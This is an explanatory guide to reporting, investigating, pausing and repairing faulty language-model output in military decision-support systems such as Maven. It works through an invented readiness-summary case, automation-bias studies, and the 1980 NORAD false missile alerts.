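# Handling unexpected AI output in military decision-support systems: reporting, investigation, escalation, pause, and repair or retirement

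## What the systems do, who is responsible for them, and what counts as unexpected output

A military decision-support system is software that gives people information, assessments or recommendations for decisions they make themselves. Armed forces have long used software to tally stocks or plan convoys. Many newer systems build on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which write text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. A staff officer can have such a system summarize several hundred maintenance records or a day's intelligence reports. A false figure in the summary can lead the officer to a bad decision, and the same fault may appear in dozens of other summaries that nobody has checked closely.

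Handling such faults takes both engineering and ordinary staff organisation. Someone has to report the unexpected output and someone else has to find its cause. Meanwhile, a person with enough authority has to decide whether the system keeps running.

### How widely armed forces use them

The best-documented system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 effort to pick out objects in drone footage. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), the system now puts data from many sources on shared maps, tracks targets, recommends weapons and proposes courses of action. In a memo of 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven a program of record by the end of September, which would give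 it a stable place in the budget. He also moved oversight from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, and wrote that the change would create "clear lines of accountability for performance, oversight, and management".

By then, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), Maven was in use at every US combatant command, the headquarters that run American operations in a region or in a field such as transport. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) reported a Pentagon official's count of more than 100,000 users that September. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) gave a figure of more than 20,000, from May 2025. The two counts may use different definitions of a user, so they show growth only roughly.

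The Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands under an agreement of 1 October 2026. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reported that about 5,500 Marines had used it in the month before an August training summit, and that the Corps now files its situation reports through a Maven application. Officials told Terrill that the system processes about 6 million pages of text a day.

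NATO has its own version of Maven, which its Joint Warfare Centre (2025) described as deployed across Allied Command Operations. The alliance declared the system fully technically capable on 22 June 2026, according to *Palantir says NATO battlefield AI has no kill switch* (The Vanguard USA, 2026). Germany and France have so far declined Maven for their own forces. *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 30 November 2026) reported that Poland had signed a contract for it.

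These counts cover the whole platform, so they don't show how many people rely on text written by a language model. US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, did build tools that write summaries. One condenses diplomatic cables, and another gives the commander an account of the past 24 hours in about 15 seconds, a job that used to take four to five hours of staff time. These claims come from one official's interview with DefenseScoop, as relayed in The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*. DefenseScoop reported no independent check of the time saved. The official counted about 33 tools from the first two weeks of the war, each with a first version due within 24 hours. About half are still in use.

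### The written guidance and its standing

The most detailed public procedure for running a language-model workflow on Maven is *TM-40H — Maven Smart System (MSS)* (2026), a training manual from US Army Europe and Africa (USAREUR-AF). Its pages are marked "draft", "unofficial" and "not for operational use", as are those of its advanced companion, USAREUR-AF's *TM-50H — Advanced AI Engineering* (2026). The site that hosts them, USAREUR-AF's *MSS Training Hub* (2026), has a notice that its material still lacks approval for distribution, and it is on a commercial web host rather than a military one. The content also has errors. For example, TM-50H dates the Pentagon's AI ethics principles to 2019, when an advisory board proposed them, rather than February 2020, when the department adopted them. The manuals are useful as an example of what a written procedure can look like, but they are not Army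 policy.

The Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit, which the Chief Digital and AI Office released in November 2023, gives project teams questions and worksheets for managing risk over a system's life. It was voluntary from the start. Tom's Hardware reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy in January 2026. It is uncertain whether the toolkit still has official backing, so it is better treated as a source of good practice than as a current rule.

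Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, has more authority. The Ministry of Defence published it in November 2024 as a directive, so British defence organisations that develop or use AI must follow it, but it does not bind the American services.

### From source record to finished product

A workflow is the fixed chain of steps from source data through the AI model to a reviewed product. USAREUR-AF's TM-40H gives a detailed example of a workflow that writes readiness summaries for a battalion's logistics officer.

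The chain starts with equipment records in a database. A data program removes fields that the summary does not need, such as locations and serial numbers, fills blanks with "NOT REPORTED" and adds plain words beside the status codes. The workflow then takes a unit's name and a date and retrieves the matching records, up to 50 by default. These records are the only current information the model has about that unit's vehicles. A short function lists them one per line, each with an equipment number, a type, a status and the reason if the item is out of action.

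The prompt, the written instruction to the model, comes next. It contains the records and instructions to summarise overall status, identify the top three equipment concerns, recommend actions, add nothing absent from the data, and state when the data are insufficient. These instructions are in ordinary English, and a model will usually follow them but is not guaranteed to.

Ordinary software then checks the model's output. The basic check covers form. All required fields must be present, and the summary must be at least 50 characters long, since a very short answer may mean that the model refused the task or stopped early. For readiness work, the manual also calls for checks that the numbers fall in a plausible range, that the unit exists, and that the dates fit the reporting period. A range check does not compare the percentage in the prose with the records, although the manual elsewhere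 advises engineers to validate the numbers as well.

The summary is stored with the time, the identity of the workflow and the model service, and the status "pending human review", which only a person may change. For an equipment summary, the reviewer is a non-commissioned officer or officer who knows the equipment, and the manual suggests spot-checking three to five specific claims against the source. Once the reviewer approves it, the summary becomes a finished product that others may act on. A fault can enter at any step, and readers cannot tell from the summary alone whether it began in the records or in the model.

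### Why correctness is hard to judge

Ordinary software calculates a readiness rate by division, so the same records give the same answer every time, and a programmer can trace a wrong answer to the line of code that caused it. For AI output, according to USAREUR-AF's TM-40H, "Correctness is probabilistic, not deterministic", so the tester has to judge whether quality is acceptable across all the inputs the system is likely to receive.

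Two runs over identical records can differ in wording and sometimes in substance. Engineers control the amount of variation through a setting called temperature, and the manual recommends a low but nonzero value of 0.2 to 0.3 for analytical summaries. Because of this variation, a normal result on a second run does not show that a suspect first output was sound.

Wrong text also reads just like right text. The manual lists conditions that lead models to make things up, including thin data, similar unit names, arithmetic and counting days between dates. It warns that no configuration eliminates the problem and advises engineers to calculate every statistic in ordinary code before passing it to the model. One of its prompt templates has the model rate its own confidence as high, medium or low. That rating comes from the same model as the text, so it is weak evidence that the text is right.

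Faults that affect only some inputs are harder still to find. With the default limit of 50 records, a unit with 120 vehicles would get a summary based on fewer than half of them, and it might look as complete as the summary for a unit with 45 vehicles, which would be based on all of them. Tests will expose such a fault only if they include an affected unit. TM-40H calls for at least five test cases before release. If a fault affects one summary in 40, five cases picked at random will miss it about 88% of the time. USAREUR-AF's TM-50H calls for at least 100 question-and-answer pairs, which would reduce the chance of missing it to about 8%.

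A workflow can pass the checklist in TM-50H and still make mistakes, because the checklist accepts a hallucination rate, meaning the rate of claims that the sources do not support, of up to 5%. If testers measure that rate as the share of summaries containing an unsupported claim, a workflow that writes 40 summaries a day can meet the standard with two faulty ones every day. The test cases in TM-40H come with their own saved records, so a workflow can keep passing the tests after the live data have changed.

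### Unexpected outputs, errors, incidents and near misses

An unexpected output is one that a competent user cannot reconcile with the source data, the system's stated purpose or its usual behaviour, whether or not it proves wrong. If a summary shows a truck company dropping from 80% to 30% readiness overnight, the user is right to question it, even if the unit had grounded its trucks over a brake defect. An error is an output that is false or unsupported by the source data. Many errors never look unexpected. If a summary gives 74% where the records give 71%, every reader may overlook the difference.

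An incident is an unexpected output, or other system behaviour, that caused harm or could have. An incident causes harm, for example, when a planner assigns a unit to a move based on a false readiness figure and the unit cannot carry the load. A near miss is an incident that someone caught before anyone acted on the output. It still deserves a report, because the fault that produced the output is still there and the next reader may not catch it.

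USAREUR-AF's TM-50H sets a higher threshold, calling for an incident response when a system produces "a significant operational error", and gives invented facts and "unexpected behavior" as examples. But users often cannot tell yet whether an error is significant, or even whether it is an error. The broader term "unexpected output" lets them report first and have others grade the severity, which determines how quickly the report must be passed on.

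### Who is responsible

Six roles recur below. TM-50H names four of them as an accountability chain and bars a system from production if any of the four is vacant. The central authority in TM-50H is the Command, Control, and Data Architecture Office (C2DAO).

| Role | Answerable for | Term in USAREUR-AF's TM-50H |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting user | Noticing a suspect output and reporting it | None in the chain |
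| Reviewer | Checking each output before anyone relies on it | Reviewer role |
| Functional owner | The military task that the system serves, and accepting its risk | Product owner |
| Technical owner | How the system is built, changed and run | Technical owner |
| Data steward | Authorising the use of the source data | Data steward |
| Central governance authority | Approving systems, receiving escalations and, if need be, ordering a stop | C2DAO |

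The functional owner and the technical owner need to be different people, because a builder who also accepts the risk answers to nobody. The technical owner can be a soldier instead of a contractor. The U.S. Army's *MTC instructors develop advanced Maven Smart System skills* describes a course that trains soldiers as "builders" who make their own Maven tools for commanders and staff. This puts the person who can repair a workflow close to the people who use it. But the builder may move to another post while the workflow is still in use, and the headquarters then needs a named successor.

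The Vanguard USA reported that Louis Mosley, who leads Palantir's British and European business, said neither the company nor the US government can switch off NATO's Maven and that customers have full operational control. He was reassuring European buyers about their independence. If he is right, a headquarters cannot count on the supplier to stop a faulty workflow, and the power to do so lies with its own staff.

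### The procedure in outline

1. The user who notices the output keeps a copy, stops relying on it and reports it.
2. The functional owner finds out who has received it and warns them.
3. The functional owner tells the central governance authority within a set time, even if nobody knows the cause yet or somebody says that the fault is already fixed.
4. Someone with the authority to do so pauses all or part of the workflow if continued use is too risky.
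5. The technical owner and the data steward look for the root cause, the condition whose removal prevents the fault from recurring.
6. The functional owner has staff search earlier outputs for the same fault.
7. The technical owner repairs the workflow or returns it to an earlier approved version, and someone else checks the evidence that this worked.
8. The central governance authority decides whether the workflow goes back into service, with or without restrictions, or retires for good.
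9. Both owners record what happened and pass the lesson to people who run similar systems.

### An invented case

The following case is invented. An army headquarters runs a workflow that writes a daily readiness summary for each of 40 units. The head of the logistics section is the workflow's functional owner, and the engineer who built it is its technical owner. A data steward looks after the equipment records, and the headquarters' data and AI office is the central governance authority.

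Nine days after an update to the equipment data, an analyst in the logistics section opens a summary that lists 78% of a unit's vehicles as mission capable. She counts the source records and gets 61%. In a unit with 100 vehicles, the commander would have 17 fewer mission-capable vehicles than expected. The summary passed the automated checks because it has the right unit, the right date and every required field, and 78% is a plausible figure.

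She has an unexpected output and, if her count is right, an error. It is also an incident, because a commander could have used the false figure in planning, and it is a near miss only if none has. She does not know whether anyone has acted on the summary or whether the problem is related to the update. The workflow has written about 360 summaries since the update.

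## Noticing and reporting a suspect output

The analyst in the invented case found the false readiness figure by counting the source records. Few readers have time to do that for every summary, so they need to know which signs should prompt them to check.

### Signs that something is wrong

Most of the signs below match the typical model errors listed in USAREUR-AF's TM-40H. The examples are invented.

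| Sign | Example | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict with the source records | The summary gives 78% of vehicles as mission capable, and the records give 61% | Count the records |
| Invented citation | The summary cites an equipment record that does not exist | Look up the record number |
| Impossible value | The summary lists 47 trucks out of action in a company that has 40 | Compare the figure with the unit's total |
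| Confused units | A battalion's summary includes an engine fault from another battalion with a similar name | Check which unit the record belongs to |
| Sudden change | Readiness falls from 80% to 30% overnight, or the summaries become half as long | Read the previous day's summary and ask the unit |

A sudden change in one unit may be genuine, but a similar change in several summaries at once is stronger evidence of a fault. If readiness rises by 10 points in twelve unrelated units on the same morning, a change in the workflow or its data is a more likely explanation than simultaneous repairs in all twelve.

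Spot-checking three to five claims, as the manual advises, can easily miss an error. If a summary makes 12 factual claims and one is false, a reviewer who picks three at random has a 25% chance of checking the false one, and a reviewer who picks five has a 42% chance. It makes more sense to start with the figures a commander would act on, such as the overall readiness rate, and pick the remaining claims at random.

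### What automated checks catch and miss

The automated checks in TM-40H can find some of these signs before a person reads the summary. An output that fails a check stays in the system, but the software flags it for closer review and the workflow cannot automatically release it for operational use.

The manual also includes code for finding invented citations. The model must list the records it used, and the code compares that list with the records the workflow gave the model. If the list contains a record the model never received, the code lowers the output's confidence rating to "low" and warns the reviewer.

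The code catches made-up record numbers in the separate list, but it would pass a summary that cites a real record for a claim the record contradicts. For example, a summary might cite the correct record for a truck but describe the truck as working when the record lists it as out of action. The code would also miss an invented number that appears only in the text, and it passes an output whose list is empty, so another check has to catch missing citations.

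Some workflows use several AI agents, programs that each do part of the job and pass their results on. For these workflows, USAREUR-AF's TM-50H calls for separate software that stops the chain after repeated errors or blank outputs and cuts off a model that takes too long to answer. The manual puts this control outside the agents because "An agent cannot reliably detect its own failure states". But the software would not stop a well-written summary with a false percentage, because that output is neither blank nor late.

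A better check for the invented case would use ordinary code to calculate the readiness rate from the records and compare it with the rate in the text. That would catch the mismatch between 78% and 61%. It would miss errors in the records themselves, because the code and the model would then produce the same false figure, and only someone who knows the unit's vehicles would be likely to notice.

### How readily people accept wrong advice

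Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy justifies. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) says that it can lead knowledgeable people to make obvious mistakes. Its case studies cover Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and Army and Navy air defences. Case studies of accidents show that the bias can do harm, but not how common it is, because cases where the operator caught the mistake are rarely written up.

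*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) measured the bias in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. In May 2025 the cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds for each picture. In most rounds they then received advice attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

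The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under who had been to university, taken from an earlier survey that two of the same authors ran in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries. In that survey, people who knew a little about AI were more prone to automation bias than those who knew nothing or a lot.

The clearest result comes from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%), against 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%) for the comparison group. These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The paper also gives raw rates of 3.9% and 9.0%, but these appear to include rounds in which the AI was right, so nobody could make this mistake.

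Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, though they say their design cannot prove it. The two groups also differed in other ways. The cadets scored 77% in practice, while the comparison group scored 52%, and the cadets took part three years later, after many people had started using chatbots.

The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Whether the adviser was a person or an AI made little difference. Giving more weight to a tested adviser was sensible given what the cadets knew, but it suggests that reviewers may question a summary less once a headquarters has certified the workflow. Good past performance can have the same effect. The paper cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than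 with systems whose accuracy varied. If a workflow gets 95 summaries in 100 right, reviewers may therefore check the other five less carefully.

Cadets in the experiment also gave their own answer before they saw the advice. A reviewer usually reads the AI's figure first, which may make it harder to form an independent view. A headquarters could instead have reviewers count a few key records before they open the summary. The experiment did not measure how often people fail to notice an omission, such as a broken vehicle left out of the summary.

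*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, found distrust of AI and no automation bias among Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers built a close replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information removed the gap. Shereshevsky, who describes the study in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), warns against reading too much into a single study.

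The Israeli experiments measured whether people would act on the information, so they are weak evidence of whether people would catch a false item in it. No real strike depended on the answers. Kahn and colleagues think early press reports from Gaza were probably wrong. Those reports described operators who approved an AI system's targets within seconds, which would suggest far more trust than the experiments did.

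Distrusting a correct output can also do harm. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress. A user who doubts an output may be mistaken, so the report should describe the disagreement and leave the investigation to determine whether the output was wrong.

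People seem to depend least on AI when they can see the answer for themselves. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) had people decide whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that labelled what was on the screen. In simple scenes, where participants trusted their own eyes, the labels made no significant difference. A logistics officer reading a readiness summary cannot see the vehicles, so this result gives little reassurance about such cases.

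Fatigue is another risk for people who review text all day. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a civilian study of how people judge the output of language models, evaluators gradually came to accept speculative answers as "good enough". They also reported an overwhelming workload, which may have contributed. Reviewers with 40 summaries to approve each morning could start doing the same, although no military study cited here has tested this.

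A headquarters can test how well its reviewers catch errors by putting a few summaries with known errors into a training exercise and counting how many errors they find. This is more direct than asking staff how much they trust AI, which cannot show who will catch errors. Surveys such as *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) examine what shapes that trust in the US military, but in the West Point experiment, attitudes to AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice.

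### Making the report

A user who suspects an output should take six steps, which need only a few minutes.

1. Stop using the output, and do not forward it.
2. Save the original before anyone edits it or runs the workflow again.
3. Save the source records, and note the time and the workflow's version.
4. Write down what you expected to see, and why.
5. List everyone who has received the output, as far as you know.
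6. Send the report, even if you cannot yet prove that the output is wrong.

The user should save the original output before trying to reproduce the fault, because a normal result on a second run could replace the only evidence of the bad one. The live records can also change within hours as units report repairs and breakdowns, so an investigator who opens them the next day may find that they no longer match either the summary or the user's count.

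The workflow should store some of this automatically. TM-40H requires every output to have its own number and details of its origin, but the manual's required fields do not include the source records, the prompt or the workflow version. If the system does not save those elsewhere, the user needs to copy the source records, and the technical owner needs to supply the prompt and workflow version.

The evidence should stay on a system cleared to hold it. The manual warns that a summary of several unclassified records can need a higher classification than any of them, because it brings the facts together. A user who reports a fault by pasting the text into an ordinary email could therefore cause a security breach. It is safer to put the output's number in the report and store the files where the workflow already keeps its data.

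The user's expectation matters because the investigator can test it. The technical owner can tell which calculation to repeat from "The summary gives 78%, and my count of the records gives 61%," but not from "The readiness figure looks wrong." Even a vague suspicion belongs in the report, along with whatever prompted it.

Identifying who received the output is more urgent than finding the cause. A planner who already has the false figure may be about to use it, and can be warned well before anyone understands the fault. For the same reason, the user should report the output without waiting for proof. A mistaken report takes some staff time, but if the user spends a day making sure, the workflow in the invented case will write another 40 summaries.

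The report goes to the functional owner, with a copy to the technical owner. TM-40H calls for a written incident procedure before a workflow enters service, and that procedure is a good place to name both owners and a deputy who covers nights and leave. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* recommends that units appoint a responsible AI officer, who would report incidents to a higher authority much as units already report mishaps. A user could then go to that officer if the functional owner did not respond.

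In the invented case the analyst sends this report 15 minutes after she opens the summary.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sent | 14 March, 07:55 |
| From | Readiness analyst, logistics section |
| To | Head of the logistics section (functional owner), with a copy to the workflow's engineer (technical owner) |
| Output | Daily readiness summary for Unit 22, number RS-0314-22 |
| Produced | 14 March, 05:30, by version 3.2 of the workflow |
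| Problem | The summary gives 78% of vehicles as mission capable |
| Expected | 61%, from a count of the unit's source records at 07:45 |
| Evidence | Original summary, unedited, and a copy of the source records from 07:50, both in the workflow's incident folder. No second run. |
| Recipients | Not forwarded by the analyst. Planning staff can open the summary; unknown whether anyone has. |
| Action so far | Analyst has stopped using the summary |
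| Unknown | The cause, and whether other units' summaries are wrong. The equipment data changed on 5 March, which may be unrelated. |

The workflow produced the summary at 05:30 and the analyst counted the records at 07:45. The unit could have updated many of its records in between, though this is unlikely, and the technical owner can check the database's history for that period. The last entry mentions the data update without calling it the cause, so the investigators have a lead but can still consider other explanations.

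### Errors that reviewers correct and never report

The headquarters later checks all 360 summaries written since the update and finds that 18 are wrong. Reviewers had corrected 13 without telling anyone, 4 had reached planners uncorrected, and the analyst had reported the remaining one. Staff had therefore caught 14 of the 18 errors but reported only 1 of those 14, or about 7%.

The reviewers had understandable reasons. Changing a percentage takes a minute, and because a reviewer's job is to send out a correct summary, the task feels complete once the figure is right. A report takes longer and may lead to awkward questions about the reviewer's own work or a colleague's. Someone who saw all 13 errors together would have suspected the workflow, but each reviewer saw only a few, spread over nine days, and could reasonably take each one for an isolated slip.

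Correcting one summary protects its readers but leaves the fault in place. If the first reviewer had reported the first error, the functional owner could have started the search days earlier, perhaps before some of the 4 false summaries reached the planners.

Software can make these corrections visible even if nobody writes a report. TM-40H lets a reviewer mark an output as rejected and add a note, so the headquarters could have reviewers reject a wrong summary instead of typing over it. If the system keeps the model's original text after a reviewer edits it, ordinary code could also compare each approved summary with the original and count the figures reviewers changed. Thirteen changed readiness rates in nine days would stand out in a weekly list.

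Fear of blame needs a different remedy, such as limited protection from punishment for people who report. In American civil aviation, NASA collects confidential safety reports for the regulator, which generally waives the penalty for an unintentional breach if the person reports it promptly. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A headquarters could make a similar promise to people who report a suspect output, including a reviewer who approved it by mistake, while still punishing anyone who deliberately falsified a record.

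Reports will probably increase after such a promise, but a higher count would not prove that the promise had worked, because the workflow might be making more errors. The better measure is the share of noticed errors that people report, which was 1 in 14 in the invented case. The headquarters can count the reported errors directly, find the unreported ones by comparing original and approved summaries, and then compare the share before and after the promise. If it also introduces a shorter reporting form, it should do so at a different time or in a different section so that it can tell which change made the difference.

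### How long a quality sample takes to find an error

The headquarters also has a quality check that does not depend on anyone becoming suspicious. Each day an inspector compares 2 of the 40 summaries (5%) with the source records. In the invented case, 18 of 360 summaries are wrong, so the error rate also happens to be 5%.

The chance that both of the day's samples are correct is 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.9025, so the inspector finds an error on 9.75% of days. On average, the first error takes 1 ÷ 0.0975, or about 10 days, to find. By then the workflow has written about 400 summaries, and about 20 of them are wrong. There is about a 5% chance that the inspector finds nothing in the first 29 days.

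This assumes that the inspector recognises every error. If he misses half of them, the average wait doubles to about 20 days. If he recognises every error and checks 10 summaries a day, he finds an error on 40% of days and the average wait falls to two and a half days.

The inspector should also sample the model's original text, not the reviewed summaries. If he samples after review, the 13 corrected summaries will look fine, and he can find the fault only in the 4 that went to planners. The visible error rate then drops from 5% to about 1.1%, and the average wait grows to about 45 days. Sampling the original text also gives a more accurate estimate of the workflow's error rate, which the headquarters will need when it decides whether to pause the workflow.

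By the morning of the analyst's report, the inspector had checked 18 summaries over nine days and found no errors. If 5% of summaries contained errors, a check of 18 would still find none about 40% of the time, so his result is no reason to doubt her report.

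## Finding the cause: the functional owner and the technical owner

The analyst's report gives two figures for the same unit, 78% and 61%, but no explanation for the gap. The functional owner knows what a readiness rate means and how planners use it, while the technical owner knows how a database record becomes a sentence in a summary. Both start investigating at once, from the same saved evidence, and the functional owner notifies the central governance authority long before either knows the cause.

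### What the functional owner establishes

The functional owner first works out what the right answer was, because the technical owner needs it to tell a good test run from a bad one. Counting the records again may not be enough, since two offices could report different figures that are both correct under their own rules. For example, one office might count a truck that drives but cannot tow as mission capable, while another does not. The functional owner writes down the rule that applies and has someone who has not seen the disputed figure recount the records.

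The next question is whether people used the system for its intended task. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) suggests asking whether the user means to use the output as the designer intended, and sorts the answers into use, misuse, abuse and disuse. A planner who picks vehicles for a convoy from a summary meant for the morning briefing is misusing it, and the remedy may be training or a clearer label, with no change to the software. Disuse can follow from earlier faults. In the paper's invented example, an air traffic controller who repeatedly gets recommendations he cannot understand in time starts to ignore them all. Larwood and his co-authors wrote these questions for designers to use before a system exists, and their example does not show that the questions work in an investigation, but asking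 them takes little time.

The functional owner also has to find out who relied on the output. Access logs show who opened the summary but not who heard the figure in a briefing, so it helps to ask planners about their decisions ("Did you plan anything yesterday with Unit 22's vehicles?") as well as about the document.

The possible harm depends on those decisions. Seventeen missing vehicles matter far more in an order to move supplies tonight than in a monthly chart. USAREUR-AF's TM-50H has designers of multi-agent systems write down who acts on the output and the consequences of a wrong answer before they build anything. If such a statement exists, the functional owner can start by checking whether it still describes how people use the system.

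### What the technical owner tests

The technical owner tries to reproduce the fault, then tests each part of the workflow in turn. The faults in the last column are invented examples.

| Part | What to compare | A fault this could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | The database records and the unit's own log | A clerk entered the same repair twice |
| Retrieval | The records the model received and the records it should have received | The workflow passed on only the first 50 of 120 records |
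| Prompt | The wording on the day and the previous wording | A new request to "highlight available vehicles" leads the model to omit broken ones |
| Model version | Answers from the old and new versions to the same input | After an update, the model counts partly working vehicles as ready |
| Software | The text before and after each processing step | A formatting step puts one unit's figure under another unit's heading |
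| Access | What the workflow's account could read that day and the day before | A new permission setting hides one workshop's records |

It makes sense to start near the top of the table, because even a perfect prompt would produce a wrong summary if the model received the wrong records. In a long chain, the technical owner can instead check the middle step first and then keep halving the part that remains. With eight steps, three checks are enough to find the first bad step, provided that the output of every later step is also wrong. This method only works if the system saves each step's output. TM-50H recommends saving outputs in workflows with several agents, each of which writes to a shared record.

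Many systems search a collection of documents and add the best matches to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. According to TM-50H, these systems most often get worse because the collection becomes outdated, as when units move or new publications replace old ones. The manual gives no figures to support this claim, but it is plausible. For example, a system might accurately quote last year's fuel regulation after a new one has replaced it.

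The manual's checks would miss some retrieval faults. One check is a weekly test of 50 to 100 questions with known source documents, which triggers an alert if the search score falls more than 10 percentage points below its usual level. A fault that affects one question in 20 would lower the score by at most 5 points and trigger no alert. In another check, a second model compares each claim in the output with the retrieved text. If the workflow retrieved the wrong unit's records, an accurate summary of them would pass.

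Some of the questions that Larwood and his co-authors ask about machine behaviour also translate into short tests:

- Run the same input several times, to see how much the answer varies.
- Make a small change and see whether the output changes by a sensible amount. In a unit of 100 vehicles, one repaired truck should raise the rate by one point, and a different order of records should not change it at all.
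- Look for a pattern among the bad outputs, such as the same type of unit or the same hour.
- Try inputs at the edge of what the system was meant to handle, such as a very large unit or one with few records.

According to the manual, "An AI system can have 100% service uptime and 0% output quality," so a clean service log is weak evidence that the output is sound.

### What each owner can miss, and how they settle a disagreement

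The functional owner sees a bad sentence and may blame the model that wrote it. He cannot tell from the summary that the records were already wrong when they reached the prompt. He may also ask for a reworded prompt, which could change the text enough to hide the fault for a while.

The technical owner can make the opposite mistake. If the model received 50 records and summarised them accurately, every technical test may pass, and he may close the report as "working as designed". He might not know that the unit has 100 vehicles, or that the summary mentions a crane when the unit owns none. He sees the system's inputs and outputs, but not the planning meeting where someone read the figure aloud.

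When the two owners disagree about the cause, they should look for a test on which their explanations predict different results. If the technical owner thinks the model miscounted and the functional owner thinks it received the wrong records, they can give the model the correct records and run it several times. Correct answers on every run would be evidence against a miscount. If the dispute is about something one owner knows better, that owner has the final word. The functional owner settles what "mission capable" means, and the technical owner settles which version of the software ran, but each has to show evidence that the other can check.

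If the two owners still disagree after a working day, the central governance authority can appoint an engineer and a logistics officer from other teams to review the evidence. Until then, both owners should act on the explanation that would mean more harm if true. Similarly, when policies conflict, TM-50H requires engineers to follow the stricter one unless headquarters tells them otherwise in writing.

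### The false missile warnings of June 1980

In a documented case from an older system, the sender and the receiver saw different things. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attack, collected satellite and radar data at its centre in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. It sent its analysis to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the American bombers, and to two command centres that served the Pentagon. The system used no machine learning, but it produced the same kind of fault as the readiness workflow, a false number in a message that otherwise looked normal.

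Early on 3 June 1980, SAC's screen showed two missiles on their way from submarines to the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes what followed. SAC staff called NORAD, where nobody had any sign of a launch. SAC sent its alert crews to start their aircraft's engines, as a precaution against losing the aircraft on the ground. Later the Pentagon's screen showed missiles too.

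The officers concluded within minutes that the data were false. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers matched no pattern a real attack would produce, and displays at different command posts showed different numbers. At one point the display listed 220 missiles as having already landed, according to *False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memo to President Carter. The alert still lasted 33 minutes from the first false display, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off.

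The fault had appeared earlier, on 28 May, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the backup command centre's screen showed 9,000. Nobody alerted any forces. NORAD opened a technical investigation, which was still going on when the fault came back on 3 June.

After the second event, engineers installed a program change that was supposed to recognise the error and stop it. NORAD also ran its computers in the same configuration as on 3 June to try to reproduce the fault. On the afternoon of 6 June the false missiles reappeared, the program change failed to stop them, and bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with entirely different hardware and software.

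GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report to Congress by its audit office, traced both June alerts to a faulty integrated circuit in the communications device that turned NORAD's analysis into messages. The circuit put the digit 2 at random into spaces that normally held zeros. It cost 46 cents, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents.

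A 46-cent part could send crews to their bombers because NORAD tested its communication lines with messages in the format of a real attack warning. NORAD sent these messages constantly to the other command posts, with zeros for the number of missiles, so one wrong digit turned a line test into a believable warning. GAO also found too few software checks on outgoing messages. NORAD staff could not notice the error because their own screen received its data by a different route and never showed the false numbers.

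NORAD made three changes that GAO considered most relevant. It added software to check that each outgoing message matched the information that went into it. It gave its own staff a display of what the other command posts were receiving. It changed the line tests to an ordinary communications format with no field for a missile count. All three would help if a different part failed, but replacing the faulty circuit would not.

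The records differ on whether the 6 June alarm reached a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders. GAO lists it among the alarms that did. Hart and Goldwater do not, and the White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, states that the event stayed below that level. The memo and the senators' report are probably right. GAO and the senators agree on the cause, but GAO checked its findings against the Senate report, so the two are not fully independent.

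### A method for finding the root cause

The following steps work for most faults in a workflow.

1. **Build a timeline.** List the last output known to be good, the first known to be bad, and every change to data, prompt, model, software and permissions in between. Include changes that seem irrelevant.
2. **Reproduce the fault with saved inputs.** Use the records, prompt and settings from the bad run on a copy of the workflow that nobody relies on.
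3. **Change one factor at a time.** Replace only the records, or only the prompt, and keep everything else as it was. Run each combination several times, because a language model's answers vary.
4. **Separate the trigger, the root cause and the contributing conditions.** Ask of each suspect whether the fault could come back if the headquarters corrected only that.
5. **Predict something new.** If the explanation is right, it should show which other outputs are wrong. Check some of them.

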